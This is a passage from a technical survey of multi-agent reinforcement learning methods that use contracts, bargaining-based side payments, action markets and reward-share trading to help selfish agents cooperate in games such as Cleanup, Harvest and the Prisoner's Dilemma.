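The same rule lets one agent block the contract for all the others. This does no harm in the theorem, where the proposer knows exactly what it must offer each agent. Learning agents are less reliable, and if one rejects a good contract by mistake, the whole group loses the benefit.

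### Why ordinary training falls short

Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents on the game with contracts using PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts an agent's policy in small steps. This worked well in several games but fell short in Cleanup with four and eight agents.

Agents trained this way have to learn how to play under a contract while learning whether to accept it. Early in training, an agent under a cleaning contract clears waste mostly by accident. The other agents pay it for this, but the river may still be too dirty for apples to grow. The contract then looks worse to harvesters than no contract, so they learn to reject contracts before any agent has learned to respond to them.

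Requiring unanimous consent makes this worse in larger groups. If each agent accepts half the time, two agents agree in 25 percent of episodes, four in about 6 percent and eight in 0.4 percent. Larger groups therefore get little practice playing under a contract. The problem is probably more serious in Cleanup than in Harvest because cleaning has no visible benefit until enough agents do it.

Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two phases, in a procedure they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the environment imposes random contracts on the agents, which observe the terms and learn how to play under each one. An agent might learn to clean when the rate is 0.15 per piece and to stay in the field when it is 0.01. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a single policy learns to serve many goals. In MOCA,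 each contract gives the agents different rewards.

In the second phase, the agents' play is fixed, and they learn only which contracts to propose and accept. A harvester can now judge a contract by what happens when others respond to it competently.

Agents therefore can accept or reject contracts only after training in which they had no choice. This is reasonable in a simulator, where one experimenter trains all the agents. Separate owners would first have to agree to let their agents practise under contracts that they might never have accepted.

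### Results with two, four and eight agents

Christoffersen and colleagues compared MOCA with three alternatives. In separate training, each agent learned for itself without contracts. In joint training, a single controller chose everyone's actions to maximize collective return. In gifting, agents could transfer reward at every step. They could generally give as much per step as the contracts could transfer, so contracts had no advantage in payment size.

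In Cleanup and Harvest, groups trained with MOCA came close to or exceeded the joint controller's collective return. They also did better than separately trained agents and agents that could give gifts, except in the uncrowded two-agent Harvest, where separate training did best.

Selfish agents can beat a joint controller only because the controller also has to learn. Learning to move every agent at once gets harder as the group grows, and the controller may still be far from the best possible play when training stops. If agents with contracts match the controller, this shows that the contracts removed most of the conflict between them, but not that the agents reached the best total the theorem describes.

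Christoffersen and colleagues report training agents in the gridworlds for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes), but a caption in the preprint, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), gives 5 million. The 10 million figure is more likely, since the documentation for the code, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also recommends it.

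The agents therefore kept cooperating until the end of training while the environment enforced their contracts. There is no reason to expect them to cooperate without contracts, because each agent would then have the same incentive to defect as before.

The agents also saw the game in an easier form than most do, as a short list of facts instead of a picture of the map. In Harvest, the list included the number of apples near the agent, which is close to the quantity that determines whether it has to pay. An agent that sees only pixels would have to learn to recognise a sparse area before it could learn to leave one alone. The lab's code includes picture-based versions of both games, which would allow a harder test.

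Groups of eight are also small for a method that needs everyone's consent. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, names larger groups as a subject for future work.

### Who keeps the gain

In the theorem's equilibrium, the proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation and leaves every other agent exactly as well off as it would be without a contract. In the planting example, if a harvester proposes the contract, it offers the planter 1, just enough to cover the planter's cost, and keeps the net gain of 2. If the planter proposes, it asks for 3 and keeps the same net gain.

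The outcome is harshest where agents have the most to gain from cooperation. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, independent learners ended up with nothing, so a proposer could take the entire harvest from six other agents and none of them would do better by refusing. The veto protects agents only from becoming worse off than they would be without an agreement.

Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, but point out that it may not matter if, for example, the agents are robots in the same fleet. Choosing the proposer at random would make the division equal on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent would get 0 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of −1.

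In the gridworlds, the proposer could set only one number in the contract, so it had less room to take all the gains. A proposer in Cleanup that expected to harvest would want the lowest rate that kept the river clean, while one that expected to clean would want a higher rate. In Harvest, the same fine applied to every agent, including the proposer. Collective return does not show how the agents divided the gains, because transfers between them cancel out in the total.

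The lab's code can also have a program choose the contract. The program uses the agents' own estimates of how well they would do under each contract, and picks the one with the highest total reward that all of them would accept. No agent has the privilege of proposing, but the agents have to trust the program with their estimates.

The theorem's result can fail when several agents may propose contracts. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* includes an example in which this leads to an inefficient outcome. One possible reason is the large reward for proposing. If two agents each demand the whole gain and veto the other's contract, they play without one.

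*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) examines fairness for agents with unequal abilities when an outside party sets the payments.

### Contracts that bind actions

Agents can also promise to take particular actions. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gave learners this option in a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and, on each turn, must either give one to another player or throw one away. When the starting chips run out, the players holding the most chips share a prize of 1. Despite its name, the game has no payments of reward.

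If all three players throw their chips away, they draw and get 1/3 each. Two players that exchange chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each, but each is tempted to accept chips and give none back. Independent learners all ended up throwing their chips away.

Each player could offer a contract that named a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two players made matching offers, the environment blocked both from taking any other action. When two of the three players could make contracts, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips.

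Hughes and colleagues also tested a milder form of enforcement, in which a player that signed a contract lost 1 if it didn't carry it out within six steps. Early in training, players broke their contracts by accident, so they might have learned to avoid penalties by never signing. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made players offer randomly chosen contracts with probability at least 0.5. Players eventually formed alliances, though they gave away fewer chips than under fully binding contracts. As in MOCA, agents learned the value of contracts only after the experimenters made them try some.

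Christoffersen and colleagues argue that no agent would ever agree to clean the river in Cleanup under a contract that doesn't transfer reward, because an agent accepts such a contract only if the actions themselves leave it better off. A transfer of reward can leave the cleaner better off even if it never eats an apple.

Their argument is convincing for a contract that makes one agent do all the cleaning, but weaker if agents can promise to take turns, since each then cleans in exchange for the other's later work. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, tested a similar exchange in a small game. At each step, two agents choose between a generous action and a selfish one. If only one is generous, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both make the same choice, both get 0.

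Without transfers of reward, the two agents in this game cannot both gain in a single step, but they can over two. An agent loses 1 when it is generous and gains 2 when the other is, so taking turns leaves each with a gain of 1. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns. With transfers, both could have gained in a single step, because the agent that gained 2 could have given the other 1.5, leaving each with 0.5.

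Each kind of contract has practical drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues object that changing agents' rewards directly may not be possible. Willis and colleagues argue that promises about actions are burdensome to write, because an agent has to decide which ones it would accept for every combination of actions in every state. Hughes and colleagues expected single actions to be too fine-grained for contracts in gridworlds. A promise to keep the river clean covers hundreds of moves, and a designer would have to program what it means, whereas an agent paid for each piece of waste it removes can work out the moves itself.

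### Learning under an agreement to act

Zhu and colleagues developed a method for contracts about actions. At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. Each agent also considers how its proposal will affect the others' decisions to commit, much as a LIO agent predicts how its payments will affect a recipient.

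In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while their probability of cooperating without a joint commitment fell to zero. This is direct evidence that they had learned to cooperate through the agreement and would have gone back to defecting without it.

The method also worked in larger groups. In a public goods game with two, three, five and ten agents, more than 99 percent of joint proposals received unanimous consent. These agents trained with an extra term that penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without a commitment. Zhu and colleagues argue that the term does not make agents less selfish, since they can still reject any proposal that doesn't benefit them. But it strongly guides them toward acceptable proposals, which purely selfish learners would have to discover by having their proposals rejected.

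### Reruns and learned payments

Zhu and colleagues also reran MOCA with its published code, averaging ten runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on mutual defection within a few rounds of training and did no better than independent learners, even though a simple contract solves this game in theory. Zhu and colleagues explain that without hand-made rules and a carefully chosen set of contracts, the agents failed to find one they would all accept.

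MOCA also failed to produce cooperation in their small gridworld, where at each step an agent gains 1 and the other agent loses 2 for every square the first has advanced towards the other's starting point.

These failures are consistent with the earlier results, because Christoffersen and colleagues had chosen the form of each contract themselves. They do show how much the earlier results depended on that choice. The contract for Harvest already contains the main insight about the game, that agents should leave apples alone in sparse areas. The agents only had to find a suitable fine and learn to respond to it. If nobody understands a game well enough to write such a rule, the agents may have no useful contract to agree on.

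*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) trains a program, called the principal, to decide what to pay for. The principal is an outside party trained to make the agents' total reward as high as possible while paying as little as it can. It sets payments at every step and can never charge an agent. The agents cannot veto the payments, but they have little reason to, because the payments only add to their rewards.

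Ivanov and colleagues tested this approach in a version of Coin on a 7-by-7 grid, where an agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Two selfish agents lower their combined reward by taking each other's coins. The principal learned payments that raised the total to that of fully cooperative agents. These payments amounted to just over 30 percent of the total reward. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under the same payments. The new agents did about as well and followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of states.

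For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that paid out a constant proportion of the agents' total reward. With the same budget, it was much less effective because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. They describe the scheme as inspired by formal contracting, but it is closer to reward sharing. The contracts for Cleanup and Harvest named the action that triggered a transfer, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they work. It does support their basic design, in which reward is transferred only when an agent does something specific, such as clearing waste or eating an apple that should have been left to help others grow.

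## Payments calculated from bargaining strength

In theory, an agent that proposes a contract can keep the whole gain from cooperation. Another approach uses a formula to calculate how much each agent's position in the game is worth. The agents must then make the payments that bring them to those amounts, so they don't choose whether to pay or how much.

### The coco value for two players

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, proposed such a formula for two players, the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It splits a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of their joint total, so both want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players' payoffs are A and B, the first player's coco value is

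max (A + B)/2 + minmax (A − B)/2.

The first term is half of the best joint total. The second term is the most the first player can guarantee itself in the competitive part when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. The second player's value is the first term minus the second.

In the planting example, only the planter has a choice to make.

| | Planter's payoff | Neighbour's payoff | Half the total | Half the planter's lead |
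|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planter plants | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Planter does not plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the agents' combined payoff is at most 1. In the competitive part, the planter prefers 0 to −2, so that part is worth 0 and each agent's coco value is 1 + 0 = 1. Planting leaves the planter with −1, so the neighbour pays it 2 to bring it up to 1. Kalai and Kalai use a game with the same numbers, which they call Sacrifice.

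The competitive part matters more when one player is in a stronger position. In another of their examples, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller earns 1 per hot dog and the second earns 2. If both choose the same place, they split the sales.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
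| First at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The most the two sellers can earn together is 240, or 120 each if split equally. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first earns 50 less than the second. The first seller's share therefore falls by half that difference, 25, and the second's rises by 25, giving coco values of 95 and 145. To reach these values, the first seller goes to the airport, the second goes to the beach, and the second pays the first 55.

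Without a deal, both players would go to the beach and earn 50 and 100, so each gains 45 from cooperating. The coco value always gives each player what it would get if both carried out their best threats, plus half of what cooperation adds to the total.

### Coco-Q

In *Coco-Q*, Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) extended the coco value to two-player Markov games, assuming that the players can make side payments and binding agreements. Their algorithm is a variant of Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-networks in the gifting experiments. In each state, Coco-Q estimates each player's future reward for every pair of actions. It treats these estimates as the payoffs of a matrix game and uses that game's coco value as the value of the state. It then uses this value to update the estimates for the states that lead there.

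Suppose the planter must take one step to reach the planting site, which reduces its reward by 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the site, each agent's value is 1 and the neighbour pays 2 for the planting, as before. One step earlier, walking to the site is worth −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 to the planter and 0.9 to the neighbour. The competitive part is again worth 0, because the planter can avoid falling behind by staying put. Each agent's value is then half the total, or 0.8, so the neighbour pays the planter 0.1 for the walk.

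In general, when the next state is certain, the payment to an agent at each step is

(its value now) − (its reward now) − γ × (its value in the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. A negative result means that the agent pays. The payments add up to zero at every step, so they are zero-sum transfers.

Sodomka and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges. Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin (2023), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, show why the values converge. The sum of the two players' values changes exactly as it would for a single controller maximizing the total reward, and the difference changes as it would in a zero-sum game. Repeated updates lead to a unique answer in both problems, and the sum and difference together determine each player's value.

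### More than two agents

With three or more agents, there is no longer a single opponent to compete against. Kuhnle and colleagues use a solution that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963 and that Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, later derived from a set of axioms. It treats every possible group of agents as one player competing against everyone else, and calculates the largest lead in total reward that the group can guarantee. For n agents, an agent's value is

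(1/n) × (best total + L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ₋₁),

where Lₖ is the average lead of the groups of k agents that include it.

With one planter and four harvesters that each gain 0.75 from a planting, the best total is 2. A planter grouped with two or fewer harvesters cannot get ahead of the others by planting, so the group's lead is 0. With three harvesters, planting brings the group 1.25 and the remaining harvester 0.75, so the lead is 0.5. The planter's value is therefore (2 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5, and each harvester's is 0.375. To reach these values, each harvester pays 0.375. No harvester can free-ride, because the formula sets a payment for each of them.

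An agent's value also depends on how easily others can replace it. In one of Kuhnle and colleagues' examples, a tall player can reach 2 bananas alone or 4 by climbing on a short player's shoulders. With one short player, the tall player's value is 3 and the short player's is 1. Adding a second short player raises the tall player's value to 3⅓ and lowers each short player's to ⅓, because the tall player needs only one of them.

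There are two ways to apply this formula to a Markov game. One calculates each group's lead over the whole remaining game, then combines the leads. The other works state by state, as Coco-Q does. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in a revised paper with the same title, call these methods HS-S and Coco-S. They always give the same values with two agents, but can differ with three or more.

Kuhnle and colleagues had not established that the state-by-state method always has a solution. Chen and colleagues prove that it does. They also prove that the solution is unique for two agents and for three agents in games with two states. For other games, uniqueness depends on a mathematical condition that held in every case they checked, with up to four agents and eight states.

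### Coordination, step by step

Kuhnle and colleagues tested both methods in small gridworlds in 2023, and the 2026 revision reports the same payments for one of these gridworlds, called Coordination. Three agents, A, B and C, each have a goal worth 100. An agent loses 1 for each move, even if something blocks it, and 0.1 for standing still. The game ends as soon as any agent reaches its goal, but agents that arrive at the same moment all collect their rewards. B starts closer to its goal than A and C do to theirs, and A and C are in equally good positions. The group does best if B waits for the other two.

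The table shows the payments at each step, with A's first, then B's, then C's. Negative numbers are payments made.

| Step | Coco-S | HS-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.6, 15.2, −7.6 | −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 |
| 2 | −5.0, −7.9, 12.9 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 |
| 3 | −30.4, 52.2, −21.8 | −16.3, 32.1, −15.8 |
| 4 | −13.7, 54.0, −40.3 | −16.2, 32.7, −16.6 |
| 5 | 12.4, −25.1, 12.7 | 0.5, −0.4, 0.0 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
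| Total payments | −44.2, 88.3, −44.2 | −32.0, 64.0, −32.0 |
| Reward from the game | 94.0, 97.6, 94.0 | 94.0, 97.6, 94.0 |
| Final value | 49.8, 185.9, 49.8 | 62.0, 161.6, 62.0 |

Under Coco-S, A and C start by paying B 7.6 each to stand still. At step 2, C receives payments from the other two. The largest payments come at steps 3 and 4, when B receives more than 50 each time as A and C move past each other. By step 5, A is standing on B's goal, and B has to pay both of the others. At step 6, all three reach their goals together and make no further payments.

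B's reward of 97.6 from the game is consistent with two moves and four pauses, so waiting reduced its reward by only 0.4. Yet it received side payments of 88.3 under Coco-S and 64.0 under HS-S. These payments reflect B's power to end the game early, and they raise its total above the 100 its goal is worth.

The two methods also spread the payments differently across steps. Chen and colleagues find the Coco-S payments easier to interpret at each step, because they depend on what the agents can do in that state and on the values of the states that follow. Under HS-S, B pays a little at step 1, even though the others need B to wait. The HS-S payments make more sense when added up over the whole path.

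### How much the choice of formula matters

The disagreement is larger in Friend-or-Foe, a game with four agents. A, B and C start one step from a shared goal worth 100 and three steps from goals of their own worth 1,000. D starts two steps from the shared goal. In the best plan, A, B and C head for their own goals while D delays its arrival by a step, so that all four finish together. Before payments, A, B and C get 997 each and D gets 97.9. If D did not wait, it would get 98 and the others would miss their goals.

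D is weak at first because any of the other agents could take the shared goal before it, so D pays them to move away. Once they have moved, D can end the game, and they pay D 998.4 in total to wait.

| | HS-S | Coco-S |
|---|---|---|
| D's total payment at step 1 | 349.0 | 710.5 |
| D's total receipts at step 2 | 998.4 | 998.4 |
| D's final value | 747.2 | 385.8 |
| Final value of A, B and C, each | 780.6 | 901.0 |

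All four agents follow the same path under both methods, but D's value under HS-S is nearly twice its value under Coco-S. Each method satisfies a reasonable set of axioms, so requiring the payments to be fair does not determine their size. The payments also require credit, because D has to pay at least 349 at the first step, before it has earned anything, and its only goal is worth 100.

In symmetric games, the methods agree on an equal division. In Escape Room with three agents, two of which must pull the lever, the best total is 8 and each agent's value is 2.67. The agent at the door therefore pays each lever-puller 3.67. This more than covers the penalty of 1 for pulling the lever, whereas the ordinary learner that worked for a LIO agent ended up being paid less than its penalty.

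### Whether selfish agents would accept the division

Kuhnle and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, gave a central program the rules of each game and had it calculate the values. The agents then take the joint action with the highest total and make the payments the program prescribes. Because the agents are told to take that action, the collective return is high whatever the size of the payments, so none of these results show selfish learners discovering cooperation. The experiments show how to divide the gain, but they cannot show whether cooperation would last, because the agents have no training period in which they could learn to stop paying.

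Kalai and Kalai consider whether players would agree to the coco value. Both players first say whether they want to take part. If both agree, they are bound to play the best joint action and make the payment. If either refuses, they play the original game. Agreeing is an equilibrium if each player expects the other to respond to a refusal with its best threat. But it is also an equilibrium for both players to refuse and then play any equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kalai and Kalai point out, agreeing and cooperating is a dominant strategy.

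The threat is less convincing when carrying it out would hurt the agent that makes it. Suppose the planter gains 1 from its own bush and the neighbour gains 5. A selfish planter would plant without being paid. The coco value gives each agent 3, so the neighbour pays 2 for planting that would have happened anyway. The formula counts the planter's threat not to plant because the neighbour would lose more than the planter if it were carried out.

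Kalai and Kalai defend this result with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If either waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. The coco value is 3 each, whether both can water or only one can. Without this rule, either neighbour could gain by breaking their own sprinkler and leaving the watering to the other. But Kalai and Kalai accept that a payment seems less reasonable if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it.

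The defence is about fairness and the incentive to avoid work, but it gives a learning agent no reason to pay for a contribution it has learned to expect anyway. In Yang and colleagues' small Cleanup maps, pairs of selfish agents did some cleaning without payments. A harvester there might do better by refusing a calculated payment, provided its partner kept cleaning.

Chen and colleagues prove that HS-S gives every agent at least its security level, the amount it could guarantee itself if all the others played against it. They do not prove this for Coco-S. Even with this guarantee, an agent may prefer to refuse the agreement. In the example above, the neighbour's security level is 0, so a value of 3 satisfies the guarantee, even though the neighbour could get 5 without an agreement.

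The agreement must also bind agents that receive payments. In Coordination under Coco-S, B receives 54.0 at step 4, before A and C have reached their goals. If B could take the payment and then finish alone, the others could lose both what they had paid and their chance of earning 100.

The calculation becomes difficult for larger groups because each additional agent doubles the number of possible coalitions. Chen and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the 4,096 coalitions in a 12-agent game, which reduced the running time from 160 to 101 seconds for HS-S and from 386 to 240 seconds for Coco-S. The average maximum errors were 0.33 for HS-S and 0.13 for Coco-S. The game had only two states, far fewer than Cleanup.

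## Markets in actions and shares in others' rewards

In a market, each agent decides at every step whether to trade, whereas agents have no say in whether to pay when a formula sets the payments. The environment only enforces the payments that agents owe. *Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of market. In an action market, an agent offers a fixed price for a named action, and the environment collects the price if the other agent takes that action. In a shareholder market, an agent acquires a share of another agent's reward, and the other agent remains free to choose its own actions.

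### Buying an action

The action market is the older of the two ideas. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2018), in *Action Markets in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first tried it in a small repeated game with the following payoffs, where agent 1's payoff is listed first:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 0 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

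Action 2 earns agent 2 no reward, so without trade both agents settle on action 1, for a total reward of 1. If agent 2 switched to action 2, agent 1 would gain 3.5 and agent 2 would lose only 0.5. When agent 1 buys that switch at the researchers' fixed price of 1, agent 1 ends up with 3 and agent 2 with 1. The total reward of agents that could trade fell for about 1,000 steps, then rose until the runs ended at step 2,500.

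The buyer makes its offer at the same moment as the seller acts, so the offer, like a one-off gift, cannot help the buyer within that step. It helps only if the seller learns over many steps that the action brings a reward. Unlike a giver, though, a buyer pays only when the seller takes the requested action.

The 2018 experiment with the Coin game shows signs of this problem. An agent could offer the other 1.25 to step away from the current coin, which is more than the 1 the other would get for taking it and less than the 2 the buyer would lose if the coin were its own colour. Over 80 runs with two agents, agents that could trade left more coins to their rightful owners and earned more than agents without a market. The number of trades rose steeply for about 200 episodes, but then fell slowly until training ended at episode 1,000. Cooperation had not collapsed by then. Schmid and colleagues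 suspect that buyers had begun to withhold offers, hoping the other agent would step back anyway, and they warn that this could threaten later trades.

### Shares, debts and too many choices

In the shareholder market, two agents trade when one offers a share and the other asks for it at the same step. From then on, the buyer receives a fixed fraction of the seller's reward, called a dividend. The buyer may have to pay for the share, but Schmid and colleagues argue that an agent with a lot at stake will give its shares away to get others to work toward its goal. The seller then gives up part of its reward without receiving any payment for the share.

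The environment keeps a balance sheet of what each agent owes every other agent. This sheet is part of the game's state, and a buyer cannot back out of a completed trade. But an agent pays its debts only once it has earned a positive reward, so sellers may have to wait, and some debts are still unpaid when the episode ends. The researchers can also let agents pay without having earned anything, which pushes their reward below zero.

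Trading also multiplies the actions an agent must choose among. Suppose each agent has five ordinary actions and may also offer to buy one action from each of the others at once. With 16 agents, each has about 2.35 trillion combinations to choose from at every step. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent make an offer to only one other agent at a time in the action market, and only a single offer to buy or sell in the shareholder market. Their formulas give the following numbers for five ordinary actions.

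| Agents | Unlimited offers for actions | Action market as tested | Shareholder market as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,080 | 80 | 40 |
| 8 | 1,399,680 | 180 | 80 |
| 16 | 2.35 trillion | 380 | 160 |

The same difficulty is the main subject of *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system* (2022), which compares ways to build agents that must trade and assign computing jobs in one move.

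### Smartfactory and Refinery

Schmid and colleagues tested both markets in two gridworlds. In Smartfactory, each agent has to visit a list of machines and earns a reward only when it finishes. Each machine is out of service for 8 steps after use, so agents get in each other's way. The reward is 5 for a high-priority task and 1 for a low-priority one, and the group does better if agents with low-priority tasks give way.

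Refinery is a purer test of compensation. A refining agent can eat a raw resource for a reward of 0.02, or refine it so that only a consuming agent can eat it, for a reward of 5. A selfish refiner eats the raw resource, which deprives the consumer of 250 times as much reward as the refiner gains. Any price between 0.02 and 5 would leave both better off, as would giving the refiner a share slightly above 0.4 percent of the consumer's reward. Consumers can contribute only payment, so this is the one-sided case in which, according to Jackson and Wilkie, bargaining over payments does lead to the highest total reward.

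Debts matter here because the refiner does its work before the consumer has eaten and can pay, so it works on credit. If several consumers are present, one may also free-ride by eating what another has bought. The reported returns cover the whole group, so they don't show how many consumers did this.

The researchers trained groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, with 20 runs for each setting. They used two learning algorithms, deep Q-networks and PPO, each with no market, an action market or a shareholder market. In every setting, agents with one of the markets earned the highest total return. Agents without a market did no better than would be expected of selfish agents, even when a central program that evaluated everyone's actions helped them learn.

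The benefit depended on the algorithm. Deep Q-networks did better than PPO in both markets, and PPO did noticeably worse in the action market than in the shareholder market. Schmid and colleagues presume that the larger number of actions was the cause. Agents trained with PPO could also have learned to make fewer offers as soon as offers reduced their reward, as may have happened with gifts.

Higher prices and dividends gave low-priority agents a larger part of the total reward in both markets. The effect was stronger in the shareholder market, where high dividends also reduced the total. The total may have fallen because an agent that has given away most of its reward has less reason to finish its own task. Every price the researchers tried was still better than having no market.

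Without a market, the refiners would probably have stopped refining, because each would again gain 0.02 by eating the raw resource and nothing by leaving it.

### The price that had to be negative

Schmid and colleagues had two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 4,000 steps. On each step, an agent could name one of the other's two actions and trade it at a fixed price. Over 1,000 runs, agents learned to cooperate consistently after about 500 steps but, strangely, only when the price was negative (they used −1.9).

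When the price is negative, the buyer receives the payment. If an agent names defection and the other agent defects, the environment takes 1.9 from the defector and gives it to the agent that named the action, so the offer is a fine.

The same group had used this rule openly as a punishment in 2021. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the cooperator gets −0.5. A penalty of 2 worked best. If both agents fine defection, the payoffs become:

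| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Agent defects | −0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. But the table would be the same if both agents offered to pay 2 for cooperation, because the two payments cancel when both cooperate and neither is due when both defect. The two schemes differ in whether an agent gains by withdrawing its offer. If its partner cooperates, an agent that stops offering to pay raises its own reward from 1 to 3. An agent that stops fining defection never gains, and it loses 2 whenever its partner defects. The negative price works because the agent that sets it receives the payment instead of making it.

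It does so by giving up voluntary trade. An agent that is fined has not agreed to the fine and does not know about it in advance, since both agents act at once. Schmid's German dissertation on market mechanisms for selfish agents, *Dezentrale Marktmechanismen zur Förderung kooperativen Verhaltens in selbstinteressierten Multiagentensystemen* (2023), argues that every trade benefits at least two sides because participation is voluntary. This is true of a consumer paying a refiner, but not of a defector who is fined 1.9. The dissertation itself says that the approach had to change from positive incentives to punishment for social dilemmas. Schmid and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that action markets with positive prices cannot be used when the goal is mutual cooperation. In their own tests, however, some positive prices did increase cooperation, though others produced little or none, and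 positive prices made learning less stable.

Agents can also fine cooperation instead of defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, fining cooperation brings in 2 every round, while fining defection brings in nothing. The partner then does better to defect, which makes it profitable to fine defection again. Schmid and colleagues' analysis found such cycles and no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the agents settled on cooperation anyway because their exploration declined. The chance of a random action fell from 100 percent to 0.01 percent by the last step, so agents that might have profited from fining cooperators had almost stopped experimenting.

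In larger groups, some agents did find that source of income. The researchers matched agents in random pairs at every step of a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 players, and more than 90 percent ended up contributing. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 contributed and fined defectors, around ten contributed but fined other contributors, and about four did not contribute and fined those who did. The fine was also far larger than the gain from withholding a contribution, which is a little under 1 in that game.

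### Shares that neither side can withdraw alone

An agent that owns part of another's reward has a selfish reason not to harm it. If two players of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma each hold half of the other's reward, each gets −1 when both cooperate, −1.5 when only one does and −2 when neither does, so each does best by cooperating. A share of a little over a third would be enough. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested whether selfish learners would reach such an arrangement themselves.

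| Arrangement | Total reward per round |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Equal split imposed on both | −2 |
| Equal split only if both opt in at that step | −4 |
| Agents trade shares of 50 percent | −2 |
| Agents trade shares of 10 percent | −2 |

The agents had no choice about the imposed split, so it shows only that sharing removes the conflict. When they could choose at every step, they opted out of sharing and defected. An agent whose partner cooperates and opts in gets −1 by doing the same, but 0 by opting out and defecting.

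Trading shares succeeded where opting in failed, most likely because shares change hands only if both agents agree. Once two agents have swapped halves, neither can take its own half back without the other's consent, so an agent that is tempted to defect still has to bear half of the damage. Swapping also doesn't lower either agent's reward while both defect, since each gets −2 either way. Exploring agents can therefore start sharing by chance, without loss, and then discover that cooperation increases their rewards. The process was slow, and the agents first drifted into mutual defection. With shares of 10 percent, they ended up keeping about 40 percent of their own reward and holding about 60 percent of the other's.

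One-sided sales are harder to arrange. Schmid, Kölle and Matheis (2022) calculated in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, an earlier workshop version, that an agent would refuse the first share in its partner's reward even for free, because every payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma is zero or negative. Their theoretical solution was a broker that knows everything, seeks no profit and pays the buyer exactly enough to accept. In 20 simulations of the resulting equations, cooperation became stable within 100 episodes, but none of the simulated agents used reinforcement learning.

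The buyer's refusal depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 3 to every payoff doesn't change the dilemma, but it gives every share a positive value, so the buyer would accept a share for free and the seller would refuse to give it away. A contract that transfers a fixed amount after a specified action doesn't have this weakness.

### Sharing apples in Cleanup

Kölle and colleagues then tested Cleanup on the 7-by-7 map that Yang and colleagues had used. One agent starts in the river and the other next to the apples. Without sharing, their joint reward stayed very low. When the environment split all rewards equally, the agent near the river learned to clean and the other learned to eat, with less fluctuation than under LIO. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents did not choose the equal split themselves.

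In the version with a choice, the agents took an extra step at the start of each episode to choose how much of their own reward to keep, from 0 to 100 percent in increments of 20 points. The higher figure applied to both agents for the whole episode, so either could prevent sharing by choosing 100 percent, much as either could veto a contract. The agents again divided the work, but their joint reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues could not tell whether it would stay there.

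The agents probably had not learned to share. In the workshop version's experiment with three agents on a 10-by-10 map, one learned to clean and the joint reward reached about 7. Schmid and colleagues report that the fraction the agents kept never settled and looked like a random walk. One of their explanations is that any fraction within a certain range may work. But under this rule, agents that chose completely at random would keep an average of 79 percent of their apples with three agents and 69 percent with two, and would give away the rest. That may be enough to teach an agent near the river to clean, even if no agent has learned to share.

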